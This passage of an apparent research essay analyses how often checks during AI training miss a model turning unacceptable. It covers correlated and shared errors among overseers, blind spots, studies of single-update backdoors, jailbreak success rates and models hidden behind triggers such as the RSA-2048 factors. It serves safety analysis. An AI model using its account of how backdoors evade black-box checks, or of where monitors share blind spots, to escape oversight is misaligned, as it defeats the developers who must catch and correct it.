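A checkpoint counts as safe here if the test found no significant difference, so the change may have begun earlier but been too small to detect. The timing also depended on the property tested and the training data. Truthfulness on a separate test deteriorated in 13 runs. In two of these, it deteriorated as the model learned the task, so the model had not learned most of the task at any safe checkpoint. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned according to the sentence test,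 on average after less than 40% of training.

The runs were very short and used deliberately harmful data, so we can't use them to estimate how often ordinary training makes a model unacceptable. But they show that assuming a constant ε can be badly wrong within a run. Averaging over the first eight updates of DeepSeek-V3.1 would have led us to expect almost no risk in the next 32.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also gives a practical reason to check often. At update 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had already learned at least 93% of the task in both runs. A developer with frequent checkpoints could return to update 8 and keep most of the useful training. A single check at the end might have caught the misalignment just as well, but the developer could then have returned only to the original model.

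Parameters can also change abruptly. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models of several families and sizes, trained with a very restricted form of fine-tuning, learned the internal directions associated with misalignment over a short span of updates.

### How much one update can change

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a single update, the shortest possible stretch of training, can turn a model that passes every behavioural test into one that fails badly. The argument relies on the fact that different sets of parameters can produce exactly the same outputs.

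A tiny network that multiplies its input by two parameters in turn gives the same outputs whether both parameters are 1 or they are 0.01 and 100, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish the two versions. Both give an output of 1 for an input of 1. One training update towards a target of 0.9 for that input, using a squared-error loss and a step size of 0.01, moves the first version's output to 0.998. The second version's output falls to about −9 because the large parameter magnifies the change to the small one.

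Bakman and colleagues show that two networks with identical outputs can respond differently to the same update. If two neighbouring layers multiply their input by W₁ and then W₂, replacing these matrices with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix A, but the choice of A changes the effect of the next update. They prove that, under mild conditions, A can be chosen so that one update on harmless data makes the network give a particular forbidden output. A wider layer can hide more of these outputs at once. A black-box check, which examines only inputs and outputs, therefore cannot certify that a model will stay acceptable after an update, even with unlimited queries.

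They also produced the effect in two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, by a different method. They trained each model to behave well with its current parameters and badly after one update on 32 ordinary instructions. Before that update, the altered Llama model gave safe responses to 95% of the harmful requests in a standard test. Afterwards it did so for 8.5%, while an unaltered Llama model stayed at 97%. After 200 updates, the altered model still gave unsafe responses to most of the harmful requests. Similar training made models reveal information they had appeared to forget, or give false answers to trivia questions.

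An update on different instructions from the same collection worked almost as well, but one on school mathematics problems had little effect. When Bakman and colleagues designed the trigger for updates a tenth as large, it failed, and the altered models did badly on the tests even before the update. They had to train for the effect deliberately, so they do not claim that ordinary training commonly creates such models. They think milder versions, which need several updates, may occur naturally.

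The theorem does not rule out the inductive scheme, which checks the next checkpoint separately. In the experiments, ordinary tests detected the bad behaviour immediately after the update. But the result weakens the case for p = 2, which relies on a model having little ability to fool its overseer after a little training. If one update can change a model's behaviour completely, more frequent checks may not make the change any easier to catch.

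Rewinding could also fail to remove the problem. Developers would probably return to the checkpoint before the update, since it passed its check, and more training on similar data would trigger the same failure. Training on different data might avoid the failure for a while but leave the weakness in place. Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to examine the parameters, the update rule or the model's behaviour after an update. Developers could make trial updates to a copy of each checkpoint and test the results, though they would only find triggers similar to the data they tried.

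### Where to put the checks

If a few stretches carry most of the risk, the average ε is a poor guide to where developers should focus their effort. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 stretches are certain to make an acceptable model unacceptable, that the others are harmless, and that a check misses 10% of unacceptable models. The average ε is still 1 in 10,000, and the risk over the run is 65%. If developers knew which stretches were dangerous, they could run three independent checks after each of the ten, which would reduce the risk to 1% with only 20 extra checks. Otherwise, they would have to run three checks after every stretch, which would take 20,000 extra checks.

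Developers may often have only a rough idea of where the danger lies. Suppose that p is 2, that checking adds no risk of its own, and that 10,000 evenly spaced checks leave a total risk of 0.1%. If the run is divided into ten equal parts, one part might carry 91% of this risk and each of the others 1%. The best number of checks in each part is proportional to the square root of that part's share of the risk. Developers who knew the shares could lower the total risk to 0.034% by putting about 5,100 checks in the dangerous part and about 540 in each of the others.

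If they concentrated the checks on the wrong part, the total would instead rise to 0.18%. They would have to choose the right part more than about 56% of the time for the concentrated schedule to be safer on average than even spacing. This could be difficult, since changing the random seed alone moved the last safe checkpoint in the Qwen runs from update 12 to update 24.

A warning sign during the run would help developers time extra checks better than a guess made beforehand. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, a model's behaviour changes some time after a peak in the size of the gradient, which determines each update. Developers could check more often when they see this peak. But the paper acknowledges that further measurements might show that the peak is itself the important transition, in which case the extra checks would begin only once the change was under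 way.

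## When errors at different checkpoints are correlated

Errors at different checkpoints are unlikely to be independent, because a fault in the overseer's software, a bad source of training data or a gap in the tests can affect many checkpoints of the same run. Correlation can lower or raise the total risk, depending on which errors are correlated. If inductive steps tend to fail in the same runs, more runs have no failures, and the risk over the run is lower than the formula for independent steps gives. If a check that has missed an unacceptable model once tends to miss it again, rewinding loses most of its value, and the risk at the end can rise several thousandfold.

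### Failures that occur in the same runs

So far ε has meant the probability that a step fails given that all the earlier ones held. To compare correlated with independent failures, we need to hold something fixed, and the natural choice is the average ε: the chance that a step fails, averaged over all the steps and all the ways the run might go, as though each step began from an acceptable model. In the running example it is 1 in 10,000, so a run of 10,000 steps has one failure on average. With the average fixed,

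ε ≤ risk over the run ≤ Nε

The risk of at least one failure is no lower than the chance of failure at the riskiest step, and therefore no lower than the average chance per step. As before, it is no higher than the sum of the chances. For 10,000 steps that each fail in one run in 10,000, the risk is 0.01% if the failures always occur together, 63% if they are independent, and 100% if no two occur in the same run, since every run then has exactly one.

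The total risk rises slightly when risk varies within a run, as in the example where ten dangerous stretches gave 65%. It falls when risk varies between runs, and this effect can be much larger.

### Uncertainty about a shared failure rate

Suppose that all the steps of a run have the same unknown failure rate, x, which might depend on the training data or on the design of the checks. Let μ be the average of x over all possible runs. Given x, the steps fail independently, so a run of N steps has no failures with probability (1 − x)^N. The overall probability of a run without failures is the average of this quantity, E[(1 − x)^N].

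The curve (1 − x)^N is convex, which means that it never dips below any of its tangent lines. The tangent at μ gives

(1 − x)^N ≥ (1 − μ)^N − N(1 − μ)^(N−1) × (x − μ)

If we average both sides, the last term disappears, because the average of x − μ is zero. Therefore

E[(1 − x)^N] ≥ (1 − μ)^N

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The right-hand side is the chance of a run without failures if every run has the average rate. Uncertainty about a shared rate never lowers that chance. If the rate varies and there is more than one step, the uncertainty raises the chance and so lowers the risk of a failure during the run.

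How much lower the risk is depends on the shape of the uncertainty. Suppose that x follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown probability, with a mean of 1 in 10,000 and a first parameter, α, of 0.1. This puts x below 1 in a million in about half of all runs, but above 1 in 1,000 in about one run in 40. The second parameter, β, is then about 1,000, and the chance of no failure is approximately

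(β / (β + N))^α = (1,000 / 11,000)^0.1 = 79%

so the risk over the run is 21%. A more extreme possibility is that x is 1 in 100 in one world in a hundred and zero in the rest. A run in the bad world is practically certain to contain a failure and no other run can, so the risk is 1%.

| Checkpoints checked | Risk if every run has the average rate | Risk if the rate follows the beta distribution | Risk if the rate is 1 in 100 in one world in a hundred |
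|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 21% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 37% | 1.0% |

The expected number of failures over 10,000 checkpoints is one in all three cases, but correlation concentrates them in fewer runs. A run with at least one failure has 1.6 on average if the rate is constant, 4.7 under the beta distribution, and 100 in the bad world. If one missed change is enough to ruin a run, developers are better off when failures are correlated. If each failure does separate damage, correlation doesn't change the expected damage. If developers could contain one incident but not a hundred, correlation leaves them worse off.

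Holding the average fixed also makes correlation look somewhat less harmful than it is, because a developer who discovers that a shared fault is possible has not usually learned that other failures are rarer than they seemed. If ε is 1 in a million, the risk over 10,000 steps is 1%. If the developer then allows for a 1% chance of a shared fault that would raise ε to 1 in 100, the risk doubles to about 2%, and eliminating every other kind of failure would only bring it back to 1%. In the formula for Yudkowsky's argument, the shared fault lowers s, the probability that everything the steps have in common is sound.

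The chain rule also explains the beta result. After t steps have held, the chance that the next one fails is α / (α + β + t), which starts at 1 in 10,000 and falls to 1 in 110,000 after 10,000 steps. It falls because a run that has lasted that long without a failure is more likely to have a low failure rate, not because the training or the checks have improved. Developers can't observe this fall, since a missed failure looks the same to them as a step that held. The chance eventually shrinks like 0.1 / t, which is slow enough that an endless run would eventually fail, but the risk of a failure within the first million steps is only about 50%.

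### The same averaging in language model tests

Averaging over very different rates has the same effect when a language model makes many attempts at each of a set of problems. If the model solves a problem with probability x on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − x)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Yet two research groups had found that the average failure rate over a set of problems shrinks much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b, which is a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed how both can be true.

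This happens because the hardest problems come to dominate the average as attempts increase. Suppose x, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Then the chance of failing all k attempts, (1 − x)^k, averages exactly 1/(k + 1). After 99 attempts that average is still 1%, even though a problem with x = 1/2 has less than a 1 in 10²⁹ chance of remaining unsolved. If x follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, the average falls as k^(−α). More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of x near zero is proportional to x^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is.

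They tested this on the two groups' data. One group had the Pythia family of language models attempt 128 mathematics problems. The other used 159 harmful prompts to try to jailbreak several models, which means getting them to comply with requests they are supposed to refuse. The failure rate on every individual problem and prompt fell exponentially. The average failure rates followed power laws, except for jailbreaks of Llama 3 8B. Every prompt jailbroke that model within the permitted number of attempts, so no very resistant prompts slowed the decline of the average, which fell faster than any power law.

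In a training run, a missed failure corresponds to a solved problem, and a run without failures corresponds to a series of only unsuccessful attempts. Runs with a very low ε correspond to very hard problems. When α is 0.1, making a long run ten times longer reduces the chance of no failure by only about a fifth.

### A claim that correlation can only reduce success

Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) make the opposite claim in passing in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*. They trained small language models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and modelled a solution of L moves as L independent steps, each with an error rate of ε, so the success rate is (1 − ε)^L. In an appendix, they treat this as an upper bound, arguing that positive correlations "can only reduce the actual success rate". They have in mind a correlation in which an error at one step makes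 the next step harder.

The claim is wrong if success means that every step is correct, as it does in their formula. For example, a puzzle might have two steps. The first goes wrong 10% of the time. The second goes wrong 10% of the time after a correct first step, but 50% of the time after an error. The chance that both are correct is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, the same as for independent steps, because the higher error rate applies only when the attempt has already failed. Overall, the second step goes wrong 14% of the time, so the measured average error rate would be 12%. The formula would then predict a success rate of 0.88² = 77%, which is too low.

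The claim can be true if errors are not fatal. Suppose a correct second step makes up for a mistake in the first, so that only the second step has to be right. Independent steps would then succeed 90% of the time, and the correlated ones 86%. The experiments were partly like this, because Mannem and colleagues allowed a model up to twice as many moves as the shortest solution, so a legal but wasteful move did not necessarily ruin an attempt. A model that tended to keep making wasteful moves after the first one would have been more likely to run out of moves.

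In a training run, requiring every step to be correct corresponds to the risk over the whole run, while requiring only the last step to be correct is closer to the risk at the end. The same correlation between errors can increase one of these risks and leave the other unchanged.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) proves a bound that holds whatever the correlation between errors. If the chance of an error is at most ε after every possible history, a chain of n steps contains an error with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n. Guo adds that dependence between steps can push the probability above or below this bound. That is true if ε is only an average error rate, but under the theorem's own assumption the probability cannot exceed the bound.

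A low average ε does not limit the chance that a particular step fails, given that the earlier steps held. If a run of 10,000 steps always has exactly one failure, at a random step, the average ε is 1 in 10,000. But if the first 9,999 steps have held, the last is certain to fail.

### Misses that repeat

How much a shared cause of failures affects the risk at the end depends on whether it raises the arrival rate or the miss rate. In the bad world, an ε of 1 in 100 could mean that one stretch of training in ten makes the model unacceptable, while the check still catches 90% of unacceptable models. If developers can rewind and each check has a fresh chance of catching an unacceptable model, the risk at the end is about 1.1% in that world and 0.011% over all worlds, as in the running example. The same ε could also mean that one stretch in 100 makes the model unacceptable and the check misses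 every unacceptable model. The final model in that world is then almost certain to be unacceptable, and the risk at the end over all worlds is 1%.

A kind of failure that a check misses every time, however often developers repeat it, is a blind spot. Let u be the share of unacceptable changes that fall into one. Suppose that the check misses any other change with probability v, independently at each look. The miss rate at the first look is then

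m = u + (1 − u) × v

which is 10% in the running example. The number alone does not show how many of the misses are blind spots. The difference appears when developers check again, because the chance that a change escapes k checks is

u + (1 − u) × v^k

The second term soon vanishes, but u remains. Changes in a blind spot arrive with probability c × u at each step, and neither later checks nor rewinding to remove other faults will reliably get rid of them. They therefore accumulate as in the product formula:

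risk at the end ≈ 1 − (1 − cu)^N

Ordinary misses near the end of the run add about 0.01% at most. If all the missed changes are blind spots, u is 10% and c × u is 1 in 10,000, so the risk at the end is 63%. If a tenth of them are, u is 1% and c × u is 1 in 100,000, so the risk is about 9.5%. If none are, the risk is 0.011%, all from ordinary misses.

| Share of first-time misses that are blind spots | Risk at the end, 10,000 checkpoints | Risk at the end, 100,000 checkpoints |
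|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011% | 0.011% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 50% | 39% | 99% |
| All | 63% | Over 99.9% |

With 10,000 checkpoints, the risk over the run is 63% in every row because the check always misses 10% of new changes. Rewinding had kept the risk at the end from depending on the length of the run, but even a small share of blind spots brings that dependence back.

Checking the same models a second time would give developers little warning. If a tenth of the misses are blind spots, a check that has missed a model once will miss it again about 18% of the time, compared with 10% if there were no blind spots. A developer who put 18% into the formula for independent repeated checks would calculate a risk of 0.012% at the end of the run, which is nearly 800 times too low. The 18% figure is an average over the nine in ten missed models that further checks will soon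 catch and the one in ten that they will never catch.

Jensen's inequality also applies to missed detections. When some changes are easier to see than others, the average chance of escaping k checks is higher than the average miss rate raised to the power k. Variation between runs has a similar effect on sound steps, making a long series of them more likely than the average ε suggests.

Even partial blind spots raise the risk. Suppose the miss rates for different kinds of change are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of escaping k checks is then 1/(k + 1), as with the mathematics problems, and the risk at the end of 10,000 checks is about 0.9%. If the check missed exactly half of the changes of every kind, the risk would level off at 0.1% after a few checks. With the spread of miss rates, it keeps rising slowly and reaches about 1.3% after a million checks.

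Developers can sometimes make misses at different checkpoints independent by drawing new test situations each time. In the example of the AI with an exception for Amazonian frogs, a check of 100 random situations had a 90% chance of missing the exception. If developers draw 100 new situations at each checkpoint, the chance of missing it at 100 checkpoints in a row is about 1 in 22,000. If they reuse the same 100 situations, the chance is still 90%. New situations would not help against a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048.

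### Faults that a regular test cannot reveal

Industrial safety engineers have the same problem with equipment that does nothing until an emergency. A shutdown valve on a pipeline may stay open for years, and if it sticks, nobody will know until they test it or need it to close. Engineers therefore regularly run proof tests to reveal hidden faults. According to Control Global's *SIS* (2018), they used to assume in both calculation and practice that these tests found every such fault.

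Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, separate the dangerous hidden faults that a proof test can reveal from those it can't. If the two kinds arise at rates λ_r and λ_nr, the proof test coverage is the share that the test can reveal:

PTC = λ_r / (λ_r + λ_nr)

A fault that the test can't reveal may stay hidden for the system's whole life, unless an emergency exposes it or a complete overhaul renews the system. For a single device with a total fault rate of λ, the average probability that it fails when needed is approximately

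PTC × λ × (test interval / 2) + (1 − PTC) × λ × (overhaul interval / 2)

The intervals are halved because a fault arises, on average, halfway between one test or overhaul and the next. The slides give an example with 80% coverage, one dangerous fault per million hours, a test every year and an overhaul every ten years. The formula gives 0.35% for the faults that the test can reveal and 0.88% for the others, or 1.2% in total. An engineer who assumed full coverage would have calculated 0.44%. The test misses only a fifth of the faults, but they account for 71% of the risk. Testing every month would therefore reduce the total only to 0.9%. If the device went 30 years without an overhaul, the average over that time would be about 3%.

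Rausand and Lundteigen note that coverage can mean either the share of faults that a test is able to detect or the probability that a test detects a fault that is present. If each yearly test in the example had an independent 80% chance of detecting a fault, a fault would stay hidden for nine months on average, and the probability of failure would be 0.66% without any overhauls. The same ambiguity arises when a developer reports that a check catches 90% of unacceptable models. The risk at the end of the run is 0.011% if every check has an independent 90% chance of catching an unacceptable model, but 63% if the same 10% of unacceptable models escape every check.

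The slides also describe how engineers estimate coverage for a partial test, which might close a valve a fifth of the way so that production can continue. For each kind of fault, they estimate how fully such a movement could reveal it and how far they can trust the result, then multiply the two. Using two estimates separates faults the test can't reveal from results that are unreliable. The engineers then weight each kind of fault by how common it is in industry records. AI developers have no comparable record of how training makes a model unacceptable, so they can't yet estimate u this way.

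A rarer, more thorough audit that finds what the regular check can't would be the training run's counterpart of an overhaul. Suppose every change missed by the regular check is in a blind spot, and a perfect audit follows every 1,000 checkpoints. The probability that the current model is unacceptable would then rise to 9.5% before each audit and fall to zero afterward, instead of reaching 63% by the end of the run. Developers might have to discard almost 1,000 checkpoints to remove a change that the audit found. An audit with the same blind spots as the regular check would find none of these changes.

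## When several overseers of one checkpoint share the same errors

Developers who can't build one check with a tiny miss rate can run several imperfect ones on the same checkpoint and accept it only if it passes them all. One overseer might examine the model's internal workings, another might run behavioural tests, and a third might read the training logs. If three checks each miss 10% of unacceptable changes and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.1%. The risk over the run then falls from 63% to 1%. Repeating a single check three times would reduce the risk by the same amount if its errors were independent each time.

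At a false alarm rate of 1% per check, the run would have about 300 false alarms instead of 100. Developers could instead use a majority vote, rejecting a checkpoint only when at least two checks flag it. That would reduce false alarms to about three, but the checks would then miss 2.8% of unacceptable changes, and the risk over the run would be 24%.

### When a tenth of the misses are shared

Independence is a strong assumption. Developers may have given every overseer the same incomplete description of deception, or run all the checks on the same faulty software. Engineers call a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once a common-cause failure, and a simple way to allow for it is the beta-factor model. It divides each check's miss rate, m, into a share β that all the checks have in common and a remainder that is independent. The joint miss rate of k checks is then approximately

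βm + ((1 − β)m)^k

If m is 10% and all three checks share a tenth of their misses, the chance that all three miss the same error is 0.01 + 0.09³ = 1.07%. This is more than ten times the 0.1% for independent checks, and it raises the risk over the run from 1% to about 10%.

| Checks on each checkpoint | Risk over the run, no shared misses | 1% of misses shared | 10% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
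| 1 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.6% |
| 10 | About 1 in a billion | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Checks beyond the third hardly help in the last column because they reduce only the independent term. Of the unacceptable changes that get past three checks, 93% are shared misses, and a fourth check of the same kind would miss those too. Halving β from 10% to 5% would lower the risk with three checks to 5.7%, and extra checks alone could not lower it that far, however many were added.

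The limit can also be expressed as the number of independent checks that would do as well. If each check misses 10% and β is 10%, three checks are almost exactly as effective as two independent ones, and so are ten or a hundred. Any number of checks with that miss rate can match at most 1 + log₁₀(1/β) independent checks, or three if β is 1%. If the shared misses also recur at every later checkpoint, they are blind spots of the whole stack, and rewinding the run won't remove them.

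The tenth is an invented figure. Software engineers, however, have spent decades studying how often separately built safeguards fail together.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In the late 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming as a defence against software faults. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, a computer runs them all on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority output. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) lists applications in railway signalling, Airbus flight controls and nuclear reactor protection. The main obstacle was that N versions cost roughly N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people have started experimenting with many versions of the same specification.

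Multi-version programming was supposed to work because programmers working separately would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million new cases and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

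Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99% of cases. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases if failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about ten times as many. In two of these cases, eight programs failed at once.

As far as anyone could tell, the students had not copied each other. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis occurred in programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line if the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

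Programs that share a fault do not always fail in the same cases. The four programs with the cosine fault each failed between 71 and 206 times because of it, but it made more than one of them fail in the same case only eight times. With the straight-line fault, one program failed 37 times and another 231 times, and the second failed in every case where the first did. To estimate β, developers would therefore need to know how often two overseers miss the same change, not just which weaknesses they share.

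Critics objected that the programmers were students. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the version written by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they later accused some supporters of N-version programming of misdescribing their work. Knight and Leveson had themselves warned that the result might not extend to other programs.

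Bishop thinks the missile experiment may be close to a worst case for unrelated errors appearing together. The program combines many conditions with "or", so a true condition hides any error in the others. An error becomes visible only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on the same inputs for every version. Versions with unrelated errors can therefore fail on the same inputs.

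Later experiments with different programs also found dependent failures. In a NASA experiment that Bishop reviews, a majority vote among three versions failed on average only four times less often than a single version. In another experiment, on a flight controller, the improvement was about thirteenfold, largely because the programs shared fewer faults. Redundancy helped in both experiments, but much less than it would have if the failures had been independent.

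### How difficulty alone produces correlation

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programmers who work in complete isolation can still fail together. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on input x. If we pick two programmers at random, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

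P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value we would get if the errors were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which can't be negative and is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

For overseers, x stands for an unacceptable change and θ(x) for the chance that a randomly chosen overseer misses it. Suppose that four changes in five are easy, with a 2.5% chance of a miss, and the fifth is hard, with a 40% chance. The average miss rate is still 10%. But three overseers jointly miss

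0.8 × 0.025³ + 0.2 × 0.4³ = 1.28%

and the risk over the run is 12%, slightly worse than in the beta-factor example. The overseers have not influenced one another. Their misses coincide because some changes are harder to see than others, which is also why repeating one check at later checkpoints catches less than its average miss rate suggests.

Extra checks continue to help in this example, though slowly. Each one catches 60% of the hard changes that remain, so six overseers would reduce the risk over the run to 0.8%. In the beta-factor model, the risk has a floor because some changes have a θ of 1, meaning that every overseer misses them. Before adding another check of the same kind, developers therefore need to know whether the changes they are missing are hard to see or invisible to that kind of check.

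Eckhardt and Lee showed how misleading it can be to assume independence, using a made-up distribution of difficulty because they had little data to estimate a real one. In their example, each program fails on average on 1 input in 5,000, and even on the hardest inputs only a tenth of programs fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs, but with this distribution it would take seventeen programs to reach that rate.

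They also found cases in which adding programs makes the vote worse. If more than half of all programmers would get an input wrong, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and in one of their examples the best number of programs was seven. Stacked checks avoid this problem if a single alarm is enough to reject a checkpoint, because an additional overseer can't cancel another's alarm.

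### Choosing checks that miss different things

Eckhardt and Lee's programmers all come from one population, so they find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties for methods A and B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

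The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both methods, and negative when cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, the pair does better than two independent checks would.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied this to several inspections of a single program, which is closer to several overseers examining one checkpoint. They used an experiment in which psychologists had put eight faults into each of two simulated railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven students looked for the faults by reading the code, and 36 by running tests. In the second program, 15% of the code readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another.

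From these figures, Littlewood and colleagues estimated the share of faults that two inspections would leave undetected.

| Inspections | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if their misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The testers missed slightly more faults than the readers in both programs, yet a code reader paired with a tester did better than two code readers. In the second program, the mixed pair missed fewer faults together than would be expected if their errors were independent. Sixteen faults are too few to establish how large such an effect usually is. But Littlewood and colleagues also proved that, in general, if two inspections by one method are as effective as two by another, one inspection by each method is at least as effective.

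Shared errors are a reason to combine overseers that work in different ways, even if some are individually weaker. For example, a model might misbehave only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. A second team of behavioural testers would add very little, because it couldn't produce those factors either, but inspecting the model's parameters might expose the problem.

Teams that use different methods can still make the same mistakes if they work from the same specification. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program. When the researchers compared the finished programs, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. In a German experiment, specification faults accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found, but for 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the ordinary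 mistakes but left most of the specification faults, which several teams were likely to share.

In a training run, the weak point is the definition of "acceptable" that the overseers share. If myopia turns out to be the wrong property to check for, overseers with very different methods could all pass the same deceptive model. Several good checks together would remove most other failures, so a large share of the remaining failures would come from the definition.

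### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Developers can cheaply use several language models as overseers of the same checkpoint. But even models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, and two large comparisons suggest that their errors are far from independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave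 the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, so they don't estimate β, which depends on how often both are wrong in the first place. If overseers can only pass or reject a checkpoint, any two that miss a problem make the same mistake, which is to pass it. The specific wrong answer does matter when one model grades another's work, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark the answer correct. When Kim and colleagues used each company's best model as an answer key, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

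In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine language models judged written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

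Goel and colleagues measured similarity with a score they call CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each gives to every option. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same average accuracies. A similarity score of 0 means the pair agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is because more accurate models were also more similar to the judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

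Goel and colleagues then divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more capable the models, the more alike their mistakes were. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, some of the similarity could come from questions that are hard for all models. But Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty did not explain why mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

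If the trend extends to audits, overseers that are individually more accurate could miss more unacceptable changes as a group. Suppose that, as models improve, the miss rate of each check falls from 10% to 5%, but the share of misses common to all checks rises from 10% to 30%. Three checks would then jointly miss 1.5% of unacceptable changes instead of 1.07%, and the risk over the run would rise from 10% to 14%. The evidence for the trend comes from models released by early 2025 answering multiple-choice questions about facts and reasoning. It doesn't establish whether newer models also miss the same signs of deception. A developer could study this by planting known faults in models and recording which overseers miss each one.

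### People who trust the same model

Adding human overseers may not remove these correlations, because people also make systematic errors and may depend on the model they are supposed to check. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people know that an AI system is usually but not always right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs.

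In the first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. They estimated how likely each answer was before and after talking to the model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which was meant to counteract the bias. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people checked long answers from the model by searching online, some with guidance the model had written. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

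Suppose that five people adopt the model's answer to every question, and the model is right 75% of the time. A majority of the five will then be wrong whenever the model is, which is 25% of the time, and the panel will never catch any of the model's errors. If each person were still right 75% of the time but their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 10% of the time. This is an extreme case, since the participants did not always defer to the model, but believing that the model is usually right pushes every overseer toward its answer.

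Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had done better than either alone. On factual questions, people who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to answer correctly. The teams may have succeeded largely because people answered the questions they already knew and left the rest to the model. If so, a person's errors differ from the model's only where the person knows something the model doesn't, and there will be fewer such areas as models improve.

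Debate between AI systems is partly meant to help judges who know less than the debaters. It works only if true arguments are more persuasive than false ones. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell on how human biases might prevent this. Adding more human judges would not solve the problem if a false argument exploits a bias that most people have.

### Dividing power among many agents

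The same difficulty arises in proposals for redundancy among AI systems that act in the world. In one online discussion, a participant argued that an AI which keeps operating and modifying itself will eventually fail in a way it can't correct. Another asked why the AI couldn't split into several roughly uncorrelated agents, each controlling part of the resources. If one failed, the others could contain it, much as a democracy can survive one citizen going mad while a dictatorship may not survive a mad dictator.

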